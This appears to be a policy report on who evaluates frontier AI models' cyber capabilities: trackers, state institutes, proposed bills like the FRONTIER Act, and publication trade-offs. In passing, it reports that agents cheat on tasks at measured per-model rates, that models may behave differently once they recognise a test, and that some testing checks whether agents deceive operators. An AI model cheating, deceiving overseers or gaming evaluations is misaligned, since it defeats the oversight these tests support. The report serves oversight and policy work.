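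OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and thought the pilot might satisfy the White House Accord, but agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise.

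A company's right to delay assessors' reports harms early warning more than a right to redact them. If OpenAI removed the technical details of a new attack method but let the assessors announce the capability at once, defenders could start preparing. They would lose much of that preparation time if OpenAI delayed the whole report by two months.

So far, these programmes mainly examine how models behave and how well companies control them. Neither has announced that it will regularly measure what successive models can do in attack or defence. EconoTimes reported Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

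### Universities

University researchers have built many of the tests that others use. Cybench came from Stanford, CyberGym from Berkeley and AgentCyberRange from Fudan. The researchers publish their methods and often the tasks, so other people can find mistakes. OpenAI relied on four public benchmarks when it assessed GPT-6 Astra.

Universities are less likely to run the same test on every new model for years, although the Berkeley observatory is meant to monitor models continuously. Academics advance their careers more by creating a new benchmark than by rerunning an old one, and the students who built a test eventually graduate. Universities also rarely get access to models before release or to versions without safeguards.

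### Public trackers

Four other organisations publish comparisons of models from several companies. They are Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing; the Shanghai AI Laboratory; Epoch AI, an American research non-profit; and Gray Swan, an American AI security company.

| Tracker | Coverage | Updates | Funding | Is defence measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | 15 developers in China, the US and Europe; cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control | Quarterly | Social enterprise that says it takes no government money | No, but it measures safeguards |
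| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Selected Chinese and foreign models; cyberattack and several other risks | Reports in July 2025 and February 2026 | Chinese state | Partly, through contests between attackers and defenders |
| Epoch AI | Models from many companies; general ability, with a separate cyber index | As new models and results appear | Mainly donations, with some paid work | Not separately |
| Gray Swan | Leading models; cheating in 25 scenarios | Launched in December 2026 | A company that sells AI security services | No |

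Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in November 2025, comes closest to a regular series of evaluations across companies and countries. Concordia AI's staff run public benchmarks on each model, score it separately for dangerous capability and for safety, such as refusing harmful requests, and combine the two scores into a risk index.

A risk score that combines capability with safeguards can hide a growing capability. Suppose, for illustration, that risk is the capability score multiplied by the share of harmful requests that a model answers. A model that scores 40 and answers half of them has a risk of 20. If its successor scores 60 but answers only a fifth, the risk falls to 12. That is good news for a closed model, but the rise from 40 to 60 is the better warning for an open-weight model whose safeguards anyone can remove, so readers need to look at the capability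 score separately.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports use two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning that a model needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. A red line marks a risk the laboratory considers intolerable, at which development or release should stop. In July 2025, none of the models it tested had crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattack, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The first report covered seven kinds of risk and the second only five, leaving out biology and chemistry. Two reports in seven months are also too few to follow models that improve this quickly, and developers are not required to follow the thresholds.

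Epoch AI is better at preserving a trend, because its combined index keeps working after the older tests become too easy for the newest models. But its cyber index relies partly on results that others publish. Its independence has also come into question once, because OpenAI paid for its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open about this with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

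Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. At its launch in December, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. These rates help to identify which models' scores on other tests need the most checking, but they do not measure how well a model can attack or defend. Gray Swan has tested models with OpenAI, the company at the top of its ranking, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These links are a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests, though they do not show that the ranking is wrong.

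## What is no institution doing, and what bodies have been proposed?

No public body regularly measures how much each new generation of models helps defenders, or checks whether its own earlier warnings came true. Existing bodies do other parts of the work, but most depend on developers or politicians. Proposed reforms focus on access to models, auditing and emergency powers, and would leave much of this measurement undone.

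### What a full early-warning institution would do

A complete institution would:

- get every important model, before release where possible, whether or not the developer wants to cooperate
- test models on a fixed schedule, with methods that stay comparable from one model to the next
- measure what each model offers defenders as well as attackers
- compare its earlier warnings with records of real incidents
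- publish results under a rule announced in advance
- have agreements with governments and companies about what they will do when a model reaches a given score
- be independent of the developers it tests and of politicians who might dislike the results.

The table rates the main existing bodies on these functions, with independence split into two rows. The ratings are judgements based on public information, so the classified American programme may do more than its column shows.

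| Function | AISI (UK) | CAISSI, formerly CAISI (US) | NSA-led programme (US) | AI Office (EU) | Leading developers | Concordia AI and Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured access | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, in law | Own models only | No |
| Regular, comparable tests | Partly | Unclear | Unknown | No | Partly | Yes |
| Defence measured beside attack | No | No | Unknown | No | Occasionally | No |
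| Warnings checked against incidents | No | No | Unknown | No | Partly | No |
| Publication by a stated rule | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Agreed responses to a score | No | No | Partly | No | For their own conduct | No |
| Independent of developers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Independent of politicians | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Mostly |

The public evidence supports the claim that no institution does all of this, but institutions are measuring attack capability better than the claim suggests. AISI has repeated several cyber tests on successive models, and Concordia AI updates its comparison every quarter.

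The clearest gap is in measuring defence. Vals AI and the Berkeley observatory both cover attack and defence, but Vals AI's scores are not comparable between versions, and the observatory has few repair benchmarks to draw on.

Nobody appears to compare forecasts with events regularly either. Anthropic has detailed records of misuse, and AISI has the best series of test scores. Someone could compare the two each year to see which scores had given warning of attacks, how early, and which attacks had come without warning.

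Outside the companies, there are also few agreed responses to a model crossing a threshold. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra when it could not rule out a Critical rating, but only OpenAI is committed to acting on that threshold. Under the American order, crossing the threshold leads only to voluntary cooperation.

The table also shows a trade-off between access and independence. Developers have full access to their own models but are judging their own products. AISI gets models early only while developers agree to it and the White House does not object. Epoch AI can publish what it likes, but mostly about models that anyone can already use. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having both, but has not used its powers to produce a series of results.

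### Should the results be public?

When evaluations are published, defenders, legislators and researchers can argue from the same facts. For example, a bank choosing a model and a senator considering export controls could both read CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The letter released by Sen. Budd's office (2026) cites that evaluation as part of the centre's public work comparing Chinese models with American ones.

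Outsiders can also find mistakes in published work. AISI disclosed the router error in its Zero Energy range, so readers know to discount the claim that the models broke in from outside. A similar error in a classified test might never become known. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the American threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert able to catch errors.

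Published results can help attackers too. AISI's finding that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro could get through a defended network could help a criminal choose which model to download. Publishing the tasks themselves would let later models learn the answers in training, which would ruin the test.

Attackers can find out what a new model can do by trying it, but most hospitals have nobody to do this. Publishing evaluation results helps organisations that can act on them, but may harm those that can't. Suppose publication leads attackers to exploit a known flaw 20 days sooner, and leads an alert company to install the fix 60 days sooner. That company is exposed for 40 fewer days, while a company that ignores the news is exposed for 20 more.

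Practical help for weaker organisations would reduce that harm. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien), Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, argues that giving a hospital a powerful model will not by itself make the hospital more secure. He says small security teams need tools that fit the way they work, and people to install them.

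#### Between secrecy and full publication

Testers could delay publication while software makers repair the most dangerous flaws. But a 30-day delay would use up 14 to 25 per cent of the time everyone else has before open-weight models catch up. A delay makes more sense for the technical details of an attack than for the news that a model can carry it out.

Testers could also publish scores and test conditions but keep the tasks private, as AISI does with its puzzles. Outsiders then have to trust the tester. Testers could partly solve this by releasing tasks once models score near the maximum on them, when secrecy no longer protects the measurement, so that researchers can check how well the old tests worked.

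Testers could also tell some people before others. The American order does this by giving "trusted partners" early access to models. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order contains no public criteria for becoming a partner, so nobody can judge whether the government has chosen well. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on the function an organisation performs, so that a regional water company, for example, could find out whether it qualifies.

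A good rule would combine these methods. The tester would immediately announce that a model had reached a certain level and say who was most exposed, give details first to those who can fix the weaknesses, and publish the tasks after retiring them. The tester would have to adopt the rule before seeing the results, because otherwise officials could call an embarrassing result too sensitive to publish.

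### Outside assessors for the American tests

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research and development centres check the government's classified tests. These centres do research for the US government under long-term contracts. The federation's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, all of which have worked on AI and cyber security.

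The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The Defense Department would choose which centres took part, and federal agencies would still make the final decision about each model. FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, works similarly.

This would give the NSA's judgements a second check by people with the right expertise and security clearances. It would add less political independence, because the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, would choose the assessors. It also would not make the results public.

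An extra step also takes time, and the government has at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it. The federation considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and secure buildings. But Theo Bearman of IAPS notes that outside evaluators already struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time companies allow them. He recommends longer access and government standards under which qualified outside testers could examine models, which would spread the work among more testers.

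IAPS researchers identified two further gaps in the order. Bearman would extend it beyond cyber security to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to AI that automates research. Joe O'Brien would include models that a company never intends to release, because companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before the public sees them. A warning system that begins with a planned release would miss models kept internal.

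The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new research laboratory for the Commerce Department. The laboratory would develop methods for measuring models and could compete with industry for staff more easily than an ordinary government office. That would address the shortage of people who can build good tests, but a new laboratory would take longer to start work than the existing centres.

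### Licensed auditors and the bills in Congress

The most detailed proposal for private auditors is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how the version introduced in July would work:

1. A new official in the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations.
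2. Each of the largest developers would have to retain one. This group covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.
3. The verifier would assess the developer's precautions continuously, with access to unredacted records at any time.
4. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.
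5. The secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable only after a fresh finding.

A somewhat larger group of developers would have to undergo a yearly audit and publish the report with sensitive parts removed. Breaking an emergency order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day.

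The bill would give outsiders a legal right of access and attach consequences to what they find. It would also make these orders the only way for a federal body to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which could limit informal pressure from the White House.

The bill has weaknesses as an early-warning system. An order can be issued only when a danger is already present or impending, but defenders need to hear about a capability months earlier. The summary does not require verifiers to use the same tests, so one company's results might not be comparable with another's. Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill sets no test of how much a model helps defenders. Coverage also depends partly on money, so a smaller company with an equally capable model would not face continuous verification.

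Developers would choose their own verifiers, which creates the same incentive problem as any company choosing its own auditor. To address this, the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress each year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further improvements.

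Another bill by Obernolte would put the government's testing centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it until 2032. That is double the centre's present allocation but only about a quarter of AISI's budget. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Putting the centre into law would make it harder to abolish but would not by itself protect its right to publish.

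In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the main dispute was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The draft might also let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

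Senator Maria Cantwell's framework comes closest to a full testing programme. NIST would set standards, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). A committee aide suggested dividing the work by expertise, with national security staff testing whether models can help with biological weapons and outside groups testing whether agents deceive their operators. The framework also has a section on using AI to defend against cyberattacks, though Roll Call mentions no plan to measure how well that works.

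| Proposal | What it would add | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Licensed verifiers, public audit reports, emergency orders | Sent to House committees on 23 July; summary of an updated version published on 19 November |
| Obernolte's bill on the testing centre | Legal basis and $20 million a year | Unanimous approval by the House Science Committee on 25 June |
| S 3952 (Senator Todd Young) | Legal basis for the centre and voluntary testing standards | Introduced |
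| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Duty to prevent catastrophic harm, power to block models | No published text; talks had stalled by 29 September |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST standards and continuous testing | Principles published on 7 October, without bill text |

Neither chamber appears to have passed any of these proposals. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending in committee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that a sponsor hoped for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests. According to Targeted News Service, the full text was still to come when Trahan released her updated summary in November. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled.

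### Getting warnings to people who can act

In 2024, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed a clearinghouse for warnings about capabilities, which would deal with what happens after a test. It would help most when a capability appears during training, long before the developer publishes a system card. It would not improve the tests, and a voluntary scheme would receive only what companies chose to report.

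The US government already has a clearinghouse for software flaws, so a cheap first step would be to have it handle warnings about AI capabilities too. Matthew Mittelsteadt of IAPS suggests a different expansion, into an exchange where AI and cloud companies pool signs of malicious agents on their networks. One company might see only a stolen access key and another only an unusual burst of traffic, but together they could recognise an attack. The exchange could also supply some of the incident data that testers lack.

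### The case against a new institution

Meserole told Congress in June that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. Developers already had voluntary arrangements with CAISI, the members of his Frontier Model Forum had their sharing agreement, and several industries had long had groups for exchanging warnings about cyberattacks. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another under competition and export law, and on whether information they volunteer to an agency could become public. He also wanted these channels to carry a few warnings that people can act on rather than large amounts of technical data.

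AI companies fund the forum, which gives it a reason to prefer voluntary arrangements, although it has a policy against lobbying. His point about speed is still sound. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days just to write the rules for licensing verifiers. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they would more than double before the first verifier received a licence.

But existing channels can close quickly. Meserole testified on 4 June and named CAISI as one of the channels to build on. Five days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre, a story that Budd's letter cites. Trusted relationships are fast to use, but either side can end a voluntary one.

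A new central tester could also become a single point of failure. If everyone relied on it, a flaw in its tests would mislead them all. If it had to suspend testing, as AISI did with its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident, there would be no new results. Developers and governments would have more reason to influence it. A developer could threaten to withhold its next model, and a government could cut the tester's budget or replace its director.

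Suppose each of two testers has a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous capability. If their errors are independent, both will miss it only 1 per cent of the time. If they use the same tasks and agent software, they may make the same mistakes, and the second tester adds little. If each tester also has an independent 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, adding the second raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 10 to 19 per cent, so the testers would need a rule for what to do when they disagree.

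Meserole himself argues that no single method can capture a model's cyber capabilities, and he recommends a mixture of automated tests, expert exercises and studies of human users. That supports having several testers. They would still need to run a small set of identical tests so that people could compare their results, and they would need separate sources of funding.

### What face recognition testing can teach

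NIST has tested face recognition software for more than two decades. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the companies have not seen, then publishes the results with each company's name. This shows that a public body can test many competitors the same way for years and still have them take part.

In 2019 NIST examined how accuracy varied between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark report that it evaluated more than a hundred systems, found significant disparities and published about 1,200 further pages of technical analysis. NIST had also developed a dataset and method that outside researchers built on for Gender Shades, an influential 2018 study of how well commercial systems worked for people of different genders and skin types. IBM updated its software in response to that study.

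The comparison with frontier models breaks down in several places:

- Two photographs either show the same person or do not, so the right answer never changes. The result of a cyber test depends on the token budget and agent software, and models can outgrow the tasks within months.
- NIST can run face recognition software on its own computers. The developers of closed frontier models usually keep the weights and would have to provide special access without safeguards.
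- A high accuracy score helps a company sell face recognition software. A high attack score can bring restrictions and extra costs, so developers have less reason to volunteer.
- Face recognition software does not behave differently because it has recognised a test.
- An error rate is of limited use to criminals, while a list of models that can break into company networks may be very useful to them.

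Whittlestone and Clark regarded even NIST's face recognition work as a periodic audit and wanted governments to produce results continuously. The lesson from that work that best applies to frontier models is to keep the test data private and publish the scores. NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation already uses private data.

### Countries that depend on foreign developers

Countries without a frontier developer can lose access to a model overnight. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

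An order like this could interrupt a foreign testing institute's series of results. It could also take a tool away from defenders just as they learn they need it.

Few countries can solve the problem by building their own frontier models. The cost of training a leading model grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run such models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining cheaper measures, such as negotiating guarantees of access, keeping open-weight models as a backup, and sharing capability between countries in a region.

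*GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) also advises governments to evaluate models continuously instead of spending billions building their own. But it recommends restricting the release of open-weight models because nobody can recall them once they are released. This restriction would take away the backup that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend for dependent countries.

Open-weight models are also a poor source of early warning, because attackers can download them as soon as testers can. Earlier warning requires access to closed models, or results from someone who has that access.

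An international agreement could supply both. Developers would give a new model to all the participating institutes at the same time, and each would run the same tests. The existing network of institutes has experience of comparing methods but no power to obtain models. A reliable agreement would need the support of the United States and China, even when either would rather keep a model to itself. The White House request in September, which kept models from a close ally, shows how hard that would be.

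A promise to share results would be easier to obtain than one to share models, and more useful to countries with no testers of their own. The British warning of December 2026 was public, so a hospital anywhere could use it. Countries can also protect themselves without access to foreign models. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and an organisation can install missing patches and replace default passwords without a frontier model.
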